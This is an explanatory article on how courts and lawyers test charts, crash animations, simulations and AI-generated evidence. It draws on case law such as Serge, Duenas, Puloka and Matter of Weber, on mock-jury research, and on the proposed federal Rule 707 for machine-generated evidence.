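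The way data are counted can change partway through a series. Reported petty larcenies in Chicago more than doubled in one year because a new police commissioner had improved the reporting system. A line chart of those reports would be accurate, but viewers would see a crime wave. A sudden jump in a long series is a reason to ask whether the definitions or reporting methods changed. Checking a chart against official figures won't reveal a problem if officials distorted the figures themselves. For a time, police officials in Washington, D.C., valued stolen goods at $49 to stay just under the $50 threshold for the FBI's crime statistics.

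#### Categories and groups

Kaye and Stern recount how Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds sued to stop advertisements claiming that smokers in a national taste test preferred Triumph cigarettes. In the comparison with Merit, 36% of the sample preferred Triumph, 40% preferred Merit, and 24% found them about the same. Triumph's maker added the ties to its own total and claimed that 60% found Triumph as good as or better than Merit. By the same method, 64% found Merit as good as or better than Triumph. The court found that the test results did not support the advertising.

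Combining categories can also hide a gap in the data. One company advertised its home pregnancy test as 99.5% accurate because it gave the right answer for 199 of 200 women. Only two of the women were not pregnant, so the company knew almost nothing about how often the test would wrongly tell a woman she was pregnant.

The most surprising effects come from combining groups. Kaye and Stern invent a university with two colleges, modeled on real admissions data from Berkeley:

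| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 300 of 600 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Business | 50 of 200 (25%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Whole university | 350 of 800 (44%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |

Each college admits men and women at the same rate, but the university as a whole admits 44% of men and 33% of women. This happens because three-quarters of the men apply to engineering, which admits half of its applicants, while two-thirds of the women apply to business, which admits a quarter. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

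A bar chart showing admission rates of 44% for men and 33% for women would be accurate, and it could matter a great deal in a lawsuit. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, and in employment cases the federal agencies that enforce discrimination law generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. If the question is whether either college favors men, the combined chart misleads, and the reader needs the figures for each college. If the complaint were instead that the university gives too few places to the college most women choose, the combined figures would be a reasonable place to start.

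The shape of a histogram, which shows how often values fall within certain ranges, depends on how its author sets those ranges, or bins. Kaye and Stern tossed a quarter ten times, counted the heads, and repeated this until they had 50 counts. Four heads came up 16 times and five heads only nine times, although the average was 4.9, close to the five expected from a fair coin. If four and five heads share a bin, the tallest bar has 25 counts and sits near the middle. If three and four share a bin instead, the tallest bar has 21 counts and the coin seems to favor tails. Kaye and Stern recommend asking how the analyst chose the bins.

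The right average to use also depends on what the reader needs to know. In one sample of wrongful death cases from 2001, the median award was $961,000, meaning half the awards were above that amount and half below. The mean was around $3.75 million because a few very large awards pulled it up. The median is the better guide to what a typical family received, but an insurer adding up its costs needs the mean.

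### What objectors have had to show in court

The fullest test for a summary chart comes from the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Bray* (1998). The chart must present the information in the records accurately and without misleading. The party offering it may not add its own conclusions through labels, captions or highlighting, because jurors would then see that side's argument each time they looked at the chart during deliberations. Captions on illustrative aids, by contrast, may reflect the inferences of the side that made them.

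The court had taken part of that test from a case about a steelworker's lost earnings. Octavio Gomez, a Mexican-American foreman, claimed that Great Lakes Steel had passed him over for promotion because of his heritage. When the company laid him off in 1980, he took early retirement and sued. At trial he offered a chart titled "Summary of Actual Damages", which the company had not seen. Great Lakes objected that the chart misrepresented the damages and belonged in closing argument. The trial judge admitted it and told the company it could offer its own.

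On appeal, Great Lakes objected to the chart's treatment of overtime pay and to its projection of future losses, which followed the wages of a colleague who had since lost his job. The Sixth Circuit (1986) agreed that the judge should not have admitted the chart as he did, but mainly because of its wording. The title described the damages as "actual", although the chart projected future ones. A subheading referred to losses "since discharge", although Gomez had retired. His retirement would legally count as a discharge only if conditions had become so bad that a reasonable person would have felt compelled to resign, and he had not proved that. The court held that the judge should at least have explained the chart's nature and purpose to the jury.

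Great Lakes did not have to prove an arithmetic mistake to win that point. The court ordered a new trial for this and other errors, including a faulty instruction on the same question of discharge. Later courts have kept the principle, and a federal court in Tennessee quoted the Sixth Circuit's *Gomez* test in 2018. The lesson for anyone checking a chart is to read its title and subheadings as statements of fact and ask for proof of each.

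When a number has no visible source, the objector may have even less evidence to point to. The government prosecuted Ira Citron, a stockbroker, for tax evasion by comparing what he spent with the money he was known to have. Its chart showed him starting 1977 with $24,412.27 in cash and listed exhibits beside the figure, including old tax returns, credit card statements and average family budgets. No witness explained how the government had derived the figure from them. The trial judge complained of "doubletalk and triple talk" but admitted the chart, reasoning that cross-examination would destroy it if it was weak.

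In *United States v. Citron* (1986), the Second Circuit reversed a tax evasion conviction because the government had to explain its chart well enough for jurors to see how it had derived the numbers, and it had given no explanation. Citron did not have to show that the figure was wrong. Neither cross-examination nor the judge's instruction that charts were not evidence fixed the problem. The court quoted a Supreme Court warning that "bare figures have a way of acquiring an existence of their own".

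The explanation can be simple. In *Smith v. United States* (1956), the Sixth Circuit approved charts that a tax agent used to explain his own computation of a defendant's income. The trial judge had told jurors to decide for themselves whether the evidence supported the figures.

An objector who proves an error may still lose the appeal if the error made no difference to the outcome. In *United States v. Conlin*, the Second Circuit found the proof of guilt overwhelming and let the conviction stand. It later contrasted that case with Citron's. The chart mattered more in Citron's case because it was the government's only calculation of his opening cash, and every extra dollar of opening cash would have reduced the income he had allegedly hidden.

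An objection to the selection of data failed in *Bray*. James Bray, a postal clerk, and a colleague had embezzled money from stamp sales. The government's charts showed their stamp orders rising over two years while their sales stayed level. Further charts, covering only four months, showed that their replacements ordered about as many stamps as they sold. Bray's lawyer objected that four months would not reflect Christmas, other holidays or changes in postal rates, and would mislead the jury. The judge admitted the charts and left the point to cross-examination. On appeal, Bray raised other arguments and never claimed that the charts misstated the records. The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions.

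The lawyer's point was fair, but he had only raised a possibility. He could have tested it by plotting Bray's figures for the same four months of an earlier year. If Bray's orders and sales had matched in those months too, the short period would have left out something important, and if not, the objection would have failed.

None of these rulings depended on the scale of an axis, and jurors may not be cautioned about one either. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Charts and Summaries Admitted into Evidence* tells jurors that charts are "only as good as the underlying supporting material", but its comment says judges may not need the instruction when nobody disputes a chart's accuracy. A chart with correct numbers and a badly truncated axis fits that description, so an opponent who wants jurors to notice the axis will probably have to show them the same numbers plotted on a different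 one.

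## Checking an animation or reconstruction

Every bar in a bar chart represents a number, so a skeptic can redraw the chart. An animation of a shooting needs more detail than the evidence usually supplies, such as where each person stood, how they held their arms and how the light fell, so its maker has to choose the missing details. Judges check a reconstruction against what witnesses said and what investigators measured. How much more they check depends on whether a person or a computer program worked out what happened.

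### Animation or simulation

An animation illustrates a witness's account with moving pictures, while a simulation is a computer calculation of what happened, based on data and assumptions. In one Pennsylvania murder trial, the judge told jurors that the animation they were about to see was no different from a witness sketching a series of drawings and flipping through them. The judge explained that in a simulation, the program produces the conclusion and the expert's opinion is based on it.

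Courts therefore require a different foundation for an animation than for a reconstruction. Newman (2006), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Michael Serge*, the appeal from that trial, set out Pennsylvania's test for an animation. It must be relevant and must fairly and accurately represent the evidence it portrays, and the danger of unfair prejudice must not outweigh its value as proof. She quoted a New Mexico court's reason for treating animations leniently, which is that if the expert reached the opinion without the computer, "the computer is no more or less than a drafting device". The other side can challenge anything the drawing shows by questioning the expert about the opinion.

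That reasoning fails when the program supplied the answer. The highest court in Massachusetts, in a 1992 ruling on computer models, required proof of three things:

- the computer was working properly;
- the data and equations were sufficiently complete and accurate, and the other side had seen them;
- the relevant scientists generally accept the program.

In federal court, a simulation offered as proof also has to satisfy Rule 702, like any other expert opinion.

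A simulation can show what would have happened under different conditions. *Seeing is believing; or is it?* (Bennett, Leibman and Fetter, 1999) describes a mock trial based on a road accident in Indiana, with the names changed. Dawn McKey, aged 16, turned left onto a state highway and collided with a pizza company's truck. Her expert measured how far the vehicles slid after the collision, looked up the friction coefficient of a dry road (0.70) and calculated that the truck had been going 50 miles per hour at impact. He then simulated the accident with the truck at 40, the speed on an advisory sign, and it missed her car by about 62 feet. No witness could confirm that result, so jurors had to rely on the calculation.

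Such a calculation is only as good as its inputs. For a vehicle that slides to a stop on a level road, the basic formula is:

speed at the start of the slide = √(2 × friction × gravity × distance)

The expert's tables gave snow-packed roads about half the friction of dry ones. With that figure, the same marks would imply a speed about 29% lower, and the animation would look just as convincing. The company's expert used a different method and put the impact speed at 30 to 35 miles per hour. Dawn's expert assumed that she started from the edge of the highway, but the truck driver said she had pulled out from the stop sign 26 feet back.

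A video's label is not a reliable guide to whether it is an animation or a simulation. In a police-shooting case described below, the appeal court discussed an animation under the heading "Videotaped simulation". It is more useful to ask what would happen if someone changed an input, such as the friction of the road. A simulation would produce a different crash, but an animation would stay the same until an artist redrew it. It also helps to ask whether the expert could have given the same opinion if the computer had broken down.

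The answer also determines whether Rule 107 is enough. The judge in *Heil v. Batie Cattle Co.* accepted an expert's animations as illustrative aids. But a party that needs a program's output to prove a speed is offering evidence and should have to lay the fuller foundation.

### Matching the testimony

Michael Serge, a former lieutenant of detectives in Scranton, shot his wife Jennifer three times in January 2001. He said she had attacked him with a knife. Prosecutors argued that he used his police experience to stage the scene by moving her body and putting a knife on the floor near it. They showed the jury a 15-second animation in which he shot her in the lower back and then through the heart as she knelt. The jury convicted him of first-degree murder.

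On appeal, Serge argued that the evidence did not support six details of the animation, including Jennifer Serge's kneeling, his two-handed grip, his combat-style crouch and the knife in the final scene. The animator, Randy Matzkanin, had worked from police measurements and the opinions of a pathologist and a state trooper, and changed his drafts many times to match those opinions. The pathologist inferred the kneeling partly from a scrape on Jennifer Serge's cheek, which fitted a fall onto her glasses from 18 to 24 inches. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court accepted that some exact positions were arbitrary choices. It held that Serge's lawyer could expose those choices on cross-examination, as he had, and upheld the conviction.

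The court perhaps should have given the knife more attention. Serge's defense was that his wife had been holding it. The animation showed the knife only after the shooting, so it presented the prosecution's answer to the central question of the trial. This was legitimate as an illustration of the prosecution's theory, and the judge twice told jurors that the animation was nothing more. But jurors who forgot the instruction would remember a killing in which the victim was unarmed.

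In another case, a driver's animation contradicted her own evidence. In 1993, Annette Cantrell was driving through a commercial area of South Carolina when she hit a car turning left into a gas station, killing a passenger. The speed limit was 35 miles per hour. A state trooper estimated that she had been going 67 to 71 when she braked, and her own expert put her speed at 57. Her main defense was that the other driver, Maggie Anderson, had turned in front of her.

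Cantrell's animation made it look as if Anderson had pulled out when Cantrell was almost upon her. But Cantrell's expert had testified that Cantrell could have seen Anderson's car from farther back than where the animation first showed her. The animation also started Anderson's car in a different position from the one Cantrell had described. The trial judge excluded the animation, and the South Carolina Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Clark v. Cantrell* (Waller, 2000). Starting the animation late left out the part of the approach that hurt Cantrell's case, much as a carefully chosen first year can leave unfavorable data off a chart.

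South Carolina courts allow small inaccuracies in an animation, but its important elements must match, or come very close to, the testimony of the side offering it. For a car crash, those include distance, terrain, relative speed, path of travel and surroundings. The animation may contradict the other side's witnesses, since the parties are disputing how the crash happened. The side offering it must also show that its value as evidence substantially outweighs the danger of misleading the jury. Federal Rule 403 excludes evidence only if the danger substantially outweighs the value, so an animation passes that test much more easily.

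### Matching the evidence

An animation can match an expert's opinion and still mislead if the opinion is weak. That possibility was central to *People v. Duenas* (2012), in which the California Supreme Court upheld a death sentence for the murder of Michael Hoenig, a sheriff's deputy. The prosecution's four-minute animation showed seven shots, most of them as still scenes with a red line marking each bullet's path. It placed the gunman where investigators had found the shell casings.

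Duenas's lawyers pointed out that the casings might not show where he had stood. A firearms expert had agreed that casings can bounce, and officers or paramedics might have moved them while trying to save Hoenig. The court replied that this objection challenged the experts, not the animation. It wrote that the question for an animation of expert testimony is whether it accurately represents the expert's opinion, even if nobody can be sure what happened.

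Parris Ward, who made the animation with his mother, a biomechanics expert, acknowledged that they had numbered the last three shots arbitrarily. The court found no harm in this. Those bullets had hit parked vehicles and mattered only because they showed that Duenas kept firing after Hoenig was on the ground, which was true in any order. In effect, the court checked whether another plausible order would change the conclusion, as one might check a chart by redrawing it with a different plausible choice.

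The *Duenas* court considered the quality of the expert opinion when it distinguished *Dunkle v. State*, a 2006 Oklahoma case in which the evidence did not adequately support what four animations showed and the trial judge gave jurors no instruction about them. The Oklahoma court held that admitting them was an error serious enough to have harmed the defendant. California has since made adequate support part of its test. Under the California Court of Appeal's *Corona v. City of Riverside* (2019), the animation must accurately depict the expert's opinion, and the opinion must fairly represent the evidence. The judge must also give a proper limiting instruction, which tells jurors the only purpose for which they may use the animation, and weigh the animation's value against its dangers. The court upheld the exclusion of the animations in *Corona* even though Corona's expert believed they accurately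 represented his opinions.

### Details that nobody knows

Many reconstructions mix calculation, testimony and guesswork. An engineer may use a program to calculate a car's speed, and an artist may then add the driver's posture, the evening light and a look of panic. Calling the result an "illustration" hides the calculation, and calling it a "simulation" makes the invented parts seem scientific, so it makes more sense to trace each important detail to its source than to label the whole.

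| Detail | Where it came from | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the room in *Serge* | Police measurements | Does the drawing match them? |
| Jennifer Serge kneeling | A pathologist's inference | Does the physical evidence support it? |
| Order of the last three shots in *Duenas* | An arbitrary choice | Would another order change the answer? |
| Truck's speed in the Indiana crash | A calculation | Are the data, formula and program sound? |
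| Faces, mood or lighting | Often the artist | Does it suggest something no witness said? |

Courts have been most comfortable with animations that leave out the last kind of detail. The *Serge* animation had no sound, blood, facial expressions or lifelike movement, and Matzkanin used stock models for the people. The figures in *Duenas* had indistinct, expressionless faces, which the court gave as one reason the animation revealed nothing about the gunman's state of mind. Jurors can also tell from a blank face that the artist didn't know what the real one looked like. Posture is harder to leave blank because a figure holding a gun has to be drawn in some stance, and a combat-style crouch can suggest training and purpose.

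AI video generators, by contrast, normally add faces, weather and movement to a short written account of a crash, whether or not anyone has evidence of them. Their output doesn't fit neatly into either category, because no witness settled each detail and a realistic-looking collision doesn't prove that anyone calculated the physics. Matzkanin spent almost eleven months on his 15-second video and could tell the court where the main elements came from. A person who typed a prompt usually can't do that, so a witness would have to go through the video and adopt or reject what it shows.

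An appeals judge in *Serge* who agreed with the result warned that using a computer did not make the animation neutral, because people had entered the data and kept revising the animation until the prosecution's experts were satisfied. He also thought that testimony and diagrams would have given jurors an equivalent picture at a much lower cost.

The animation in that case reportedly cost between $10,000 and $20,000, while Serge's publicly funded defense had $10,000 for everything. Serge had not raised this at trial, so the court did not decide his appeal on it, but it told trial judges to consider such differences in resources in future. Chief Justice Cappy added that judges should consider whether a defense animation would reduce the prejudice, and that this would often mean paying for one. Weinstein, who was generally enthusiastic about courtroom technology, also thought judges could use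 their discretion when one side had far greater resources. Cheap AI tools may narrow that gap, though the defense would still need an expert to check the other side's video.

### When a judge fears the picture itself

Some objections concern the power of moving pictures, even when nobody has shown that a detail is wrong. In *Gladhill v. General Motors*, a driver who had crashed into a utility pole blamed his brakes. Both sides agreed that he had been driving at night, downhill, on a sharp curve, but General Motors showed jurors a video of a test with an experienced driver in daylight on a flat, straight road. The Fourth Circuit rejected the video. It later explained that a re-creation should include the conditions the parties don't dispute, even though the disputed events can't be settled in advance.

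Twelve years after deciding *Gladhill*, the Fourth Circuit considered an animation in *Hinkle v. City of Clarksburg West Virginia* (1996). Police officer Lanny Lake had shot Bea Wilson after a standoff in Clarksburg, and Wilson's family said that Lake had shot him in the back. The defense animation showed Wilson raising a shotgun and Lake shooting him in the chest. The court saw no practical difference between the power of a filmed re-creation and that of an animated one, but it upheld the use of the animation because the trial judge had told jurors that it was one expert's evaluation of the evidence, not a re-creation. The judges were confident that jurors had understood this, because the circumstances of the shooting were what the parties disputed. They advised trial judges to watch such videos first without the jury.

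In *Racz v. R.T. Merryman Trucking* (1994), a federal judge in Pennsylvania barred the trucking company from showing its expert's computer reconstruction of an accident. Citing the adage "seeing is believing", he reasoned that jurors might give the animation too much weight and might accept the expert's data and premises more readily than if they had to compare his words with the other testimony. The judge also thought lawyers would struggle on cross-examination to undo the impression that a computer's version was more accurate than a spoken one. Duenas's lawyers later made much the same argument in California and lost.

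### What happened when researchers tested mock jurors

Bennett and colleagues quoted the *Racz* ruling at the start of their article and then tested its premise using the Indiana crash. They had 525 students watch a four-hour videotaped trial and deliberate in 83 juries. Forty-five juries saw about two minutes of simulations during the testimony of Dawn's expert. The other 38 heard him give essentially the same testimony with charts and an aerial photograph.

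The simulations did not help Dawn. Juries that saw them assigned 17.2% of the fault to the pizza company, compared with 21.2% for the other juries. They awarded her an average of $1.63 million, while the other juries awarded $1.69 million. Differences of that size could easily have arisen by chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the simulations' true effect on the company's share of the fault was between a fall of 12 percentage points and a rise of 4.

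The rest of the trial may have distracted jurors from the two-minute video, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 104 students, who decided individually right after the expert testified. Those who saw the simulations put 43.2% of the fault on the company, compared with 39.1% among those who didn't. That difference could also have been chance, but the smaller sample leaves more room for a real effect, perhaps as large as 14 points. The students rated the simulations as high-quality evidence, so poor production probably doesn't explain the lack of a clear effect. The plaintiff's lawyer in the real case, who had interviewed jurors, was convinced that the same simulations had been decisive.

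Bennett and colleagues suggested that jurors who drive can understand a car crash from a clear verbal explanation. Consistent with this, Dunn, Salovey and Feigenson (2006), in *The Jury Persuaded (and Not)*, compared animations with diagrams and found that the animations influenced mock jurors in a plane crash case but not in a car accident case. Few people have their own mental picture of a failing aircraft to compare with an animation.

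An earlier study gives more support to the judge in *Racz*. In *Computer-Animated Displays and the Jury*, Kassin and Dunn (1997) showed mock jurors a trial over whether a man who fell to his death had slipped or jumped. They varied the physical evidence to favor one explanation or the other. In one experiment, a neutral animation made jurors more likely to reach verdicts that agreed with the physical evidence. In the other, an animation depicting one side's theory made jurors more likely to reach judgments that contradicted the evidence.

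These results conflict on whether animations sway jurors, but the conflict is smaller once we consider what other evidence the jurors had. In the Indiana case, both groups heard the expert describe what the simulations showed. In the second experiment on the fatal fall, a partisan animation could pull jurors away from physical evidence that pointed elsewhere. The danger is therefore probably greatest when the event is unfamiliar and the animation departs from the physical evidence. *Clark* and *Dunkle* guard against such departures, but the usual tests don't require a judge to consider whether the event is unfamiliar.

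Virtual reality puts viewers inside the scene. In *Bringing the Jury to the Scene of the Crime*, Reichherzer and colleagues (2021) had 30 people examine a simulated hit-and-run scene either through a headset or in photographs. The headset group remembered the layout better. Most of them also chose the more serious verdict, causing death by dangerous driving, while the photograph group split about evenly. The study was small, and people can agree on a wrong verdict, so it doesn't show that the headset led to better verdicts. Courts have begun to encounter the technology. In December 2024, Florida judge Andrew Siegel wore a headset at a hearing to view a defense reconstruction of an alleged assault from the defendant's viewpoint.

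### Genuine footage at the wrong speed

A video can mislead even if every frame is authentic. Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016), in *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, showed people surveillance footage of a real murder or broadcast replays of violent contact in professional football. Across four experiments with 1,610 participants, viewers who saw the action in slow motion judged it more intentional than those who saw it at normal speed, partly because they felt the person had more time to act, even when they knew how much time had really passed.

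That is a serious problem in a murder trial, where the degree of murder can depend on whether the killer had time to think. In four further experiments with 2,737 participants, playing the footage at both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it. An on-screen clock is also unlikely to be enough by itself, since knowing the real duration did not remove the bias.

The same question arises for animations, which often slow or stop the action. The simulations in the Indiana case ran two minutes and included a slow-motion replay, and the *Duenas* animation took four minutes to show seven shots. When the California court considered whether that animation implied premeditation, it looked at the figures' faces and movements and did not discuss the pace. The slow-motion experiments used real footage, so they don't prove that a series of still scenes has the same effect. A careful judge could ask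 to see the sequence once in real time, if its actual duration is known.

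## Testing the method, the expert and the AI system behind a visual

An animation that follows an expert's opinion exactly also reproduces the expert's mistakes, and a chart with an undistorted axis can plot unreliable figures. An opponent who finds nothing wrong with the visual can still challenge the work behind it. Rule 702 requires judges to screen that work, a duty lawyers call gatekeeping.

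### What the expert's side has to prove

Under Rule 702, the side calling an expert has to show that the opinion helps the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

Since December 2023, the rule has also stated how convincing this showing must be: each point has to be more likely true than not. The Supreme Court had set that standard for admissibility questions in 1987, but Rule 702 didn't contain the words. Many courts and litigants therefore treated thin data or careless application as something for jurors to weigh, according to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. (Judge Jesse Furman now chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules.)

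A judge who doubts the survey behind a pie chart should decide whether the survey is good enough before admitting the chart, rather than leave the doubt to cross-examination. The side offering the chart doesn't have to prove that the chart's conclusion is right, so a judge may admit two experts whose charts contradict each other.

Rule 702 doesn't define "reliable". Judges usually start from a list in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether an anti-nausea drug caused birth defects. The Court offered the list as a flexible guide. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), it extended the judge's duty to experts who are not scientists, such as the tire analyst in that case. The list adapts fairly easily to a chart that an AI model made from a company's records:

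| *Daubert* factor | What to ask about the chart |
|---|---|
| Can someone test the method, and has anyone done so? | Did anyone check a sample of the model's figures by hand? |
| Peer review and publication | Has anyone outside the developer published tests on this kind of task? |
| Known or potential error rate | How often is the model wrong, and are its errors spread evenly across the bars? |
| Standards for using the method | Did the operator follow a written procedure and keep the prompt and the model's version? |
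| General acceptance | Do people who do this work for a living rely on the model for it? |

Some state courts still use an older test from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case about a forerunner of the lie detector. Under *Frye*, the only question is whether the relevant field generally accepts the method. A new method can pass *Daubert* if someone has tested it well, but it will probably fail *Frye* until specialists adopt it. Washington and New York use *Frye*, and the two best-known rulings on AI evidence come from those states.

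### Four common lines of attack

Suppose the grocery chain that is suing its freezer supplier has an AI model read all 40,000 repair records, decide which ones describe a breakdown, and draw a bar chart of the totals. The chain's expert then presents the chart.

#### Unsound data

The supplier would start with the records. If some stores began logging repairs only in the second year, the bars would rise because record-keeping improved, as Chicago's larceny figures once did. The expert may rely on other people's records but should be able to explain how those people kept them.

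With an AI system, there is also the training data to ask about. A model trained on few Spanish repair notes may misread the Spanish notes from some of the stores.

#### Hidden assumptions

Someone also had to decide what counts as a breakdown. A failed compressor surely does, but a worn door seal is arguable. Every count needs a definition, so the fault is in not stating it, because the other side then can't try a different one. In the Indiana crash simulation, the expert had stated his friction figure, so anyone could substitute the value for a snowy road.

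When a person uses a chatbot, the assumption is often in the wording of the prompt. In *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026), Ontario appeal judge Peter Lauwers says that asking an AI system to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues would produce a materially different answer from asking it to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity. A request to find "evidence that the freezers are failing" could similarly return repairs that a neutral request would leave out.

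#### Untested software

The chain might reply that its model is 95% accurate. Suppose the model finds 95% of the real breakdowns and wrongly counts 5% of the other repairs as breakdowns. Suppose also that breakdowns held steady at 1,000 a year while routine repairs grew because the chain had started servicing its freezers more often.

| Year | Real breakdowns | Other repairs | Real breakdowns counted | Other repairs counted by mistake | Height of the bar |
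|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 950 | 400 | 1,350 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 13,000 | 950 | 650 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 950 | 800 | 1,750 |

The chart shows breakdowns rising by 30% when they did not rise at all. Checking the bars against the model's own counts would reveal nothing, because they match. The supplier needs the model's two error rates, which it can estimate by having people read a random sample of records from each year. It can then correct each bar:

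real breakdowns = (bar − false-alarm rate × all records) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the third year, this gives (1,750 − 0.05 × 17,000) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) = 1,000. An overall accuracy figure is therefore a poor way to address the *Daubert* factor on error rates, because small errors can create a trend if the mix of records changes.

#### A conclusion that the data do not support

If the expert testifies that a defective compressor caused the breakdowns, the supplier can object that even perfect counts of the breakdowns don't show what caused them. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too wide, and need not accept one connected to the data only by the expert's word.

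In a chart, the leap from data to conclusion often occurs in the title, as it did in *Gomez*. A title such as "Breakdowns caused by defective compressors" would itself be an expert opinion.

### A sharper video and a damages figure

In 2024, a Washington state judge considered a video that software had altered. Joshua Puloka was on trial for a triple killing, and a bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. The footage was blurry. Puloka's lawyers hired a videographer and filmmaker with no forensic training, who ran it through Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*.

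The prosecution's expert testified that the AI-enhanced video contained information not in the original file, and that its shapes and colors had changed. The expert also cited warnings about such enhancement tools from a working group of law enforcement video examiners. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports that the judge, Leroy McCullough, considered AI enhancement a novel technique in a criminal trial, so the defense had to show that specialists accepted it. The defense failed, and he excluded the enhanced video.

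Gizmodo quotes McCullough as writing that the software used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". He also feared that the video would muddle the eyewitness testimony and lead to a long trial within the trial about the software. According to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, he objected partly because neither the defense's expert nor anyone else in court could evaluate what the software had done.

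Jurors could reasonably have taken the sharper video for a better view of the shooting, though part of it was the program's estimate of what a sharp video would look like. No clear recording of the shooting existed for comparison, but the defense could have tested the software by blurring a sharp video of something else, enhancing the blurred copy and comparing the result with the original. That would have given the judge an error rate, though one good test would not have established general acceptance under *Frye*.

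The New York case, *Matter of Weber*, concerned a damages figure. Owen Weber, the beneficiary of a family trust, complained that the trustee had kept a property and used it for her own travel. His expert, Charles Ranson, argued that she should have sold it earlier and invested the money. eDiscovery Today's *Judge Used Copilot to Check Expert's Work, Got 3 Different Answers* (2024) reports that the judge found this testimony speculative and noted that Ranson lacked real estate expertise. Ranson had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, in calculating the damages.

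Ranson could not remember what he had asked Copilot, and he didn't know what sources it had used. He maintained that people in his field accepted such tools but could not name a publication to support that. Schopf (2024), in *Matter of Weber*, then used three court computers to ask Copilot what $250,000 would have grown to in a particular investment fund between the end of 2004 and January 2021. The answers were roughly $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000, and he concluded that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

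That experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The answers differ by about 0.3%, which would hardly matter to most damages awards, and even identical answers could all have been wrong. A better test would have been to compare Copilot's figure with the fund's actual past growth, which anyone can calculate from its published prices and dividends. The bigger defect was that Ranson could not explain his own figure, so the trustee's lawyers had no prompt or calculation to check.

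Schopf ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that a *Frye* hearing should be held before the evidence is admitted. In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, Goldman objects to a special disclosure duty for AI, arguing that experts already have to explain their methods. An expert who uses a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over, so one who asks a chatbot for a valuation should hand over the queries. This seems right for experts, but the argument helps less when there is no expert, because then nobody has a duty to explain the method.

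Later federal rulings have depended on how much the expert relied on the chatbot. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, a 2025 New York case about a splitting maul, the expert had asked ChatGPT about his conclusions only after writing his report. The judge found no sign that the chatbot had produced the opinion and let him testify. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a 2025 case about Minnesota's law on political deepfakes, an expert on misinformation had used GPT-4o while drafting his declaration. The judge excluded the declaration, which cited articles that did not exist. As when telling an animation from a simulation, it helps to ask whether the expert could have reached the same opinion without the computer.

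### When nobody answers for the output

Rule 702 governs witnesses, so it doesn't clearly apply when a lawyer offers an AI system's output directly, or through a clerk who typed the question and printed the answer. Furman's report gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but has no idea how it works. A party could therefore avoid the rule's requirements by not hiring an expert.

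The committee drafted a new Rule 707 rather than amend Rule 702, which covers all kinds of experts and which it had just changed in 2023. It published the draft for comment in August 2025. Under the draft, "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert had to meet Rule 702's four requirements if it would have counted as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

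The committee's minutes record 59 written comments by the February 16, 2026 deadline, of which 3 supported the draft as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Baker Botts, a law firm, puts the total at more than 70, perhaps because the firm included late ones.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad because it might cover emails, faxes and data copied from a phone. Others found the exemption for simple instruments vague. Some wanted parties to give notice of AI evidence before trial, and some wanted separate standards for AI. The committee kept Rule 702's standards because experts also use AI, and separate standards would subject an expert's testimony to two sets of rules.

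The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) raised a more basic objection and urged the committee to reject the draft. It argued that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence, because setting conditions for AI output without an expert would confirm that a party could do without one. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* took the other side, on the grounds that AI output often does the job of expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Both points are reasonable. The foundation's is strongest where judges already insist on an expert, and the college's is strongest where judges admit the output through a clerk.

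There was also disagreement about whether the problem exists yet. One witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched the case law as of January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The Department of Justice also called the problem anticipatory and preferred no rule. But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee in May that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Both accounts can be true, because a case law search misses evidence that a judge admitted without writing an opinion.

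Owens said that an exact copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert, but she worried about feeding that copy into an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships, because the tool is then doing an expert's work. Her distinction also suits charts. A model that plots monthly totals from a table is only drawing, but one that first decides which of 40,000 repair notes describe breakdowns is also making judgments.

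### The May 2026 redraft

The committee considered three new versions. One required an expert to establish reliability, and another also required the expert to testify at trial. Members preferred the third, which normally requires an expert but leaves a way around the requirement:

| | Published draft, August 2025 | Redraft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated" evidence | A product of "artificial intelligence" |
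| Standard | Rule 702's four requirements, by reference | The same requirements, written out |
| Expert | No separate requirement | Ordinarily needed to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence; other proof in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Only in the explanatory note | Required by the rule |
| Exempt | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |

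The redraft takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 statute. The definition covers a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This is still broad, since a spreadsheet's trend line makes predictions. The Department of Justice pointed out that it uses a different definition.

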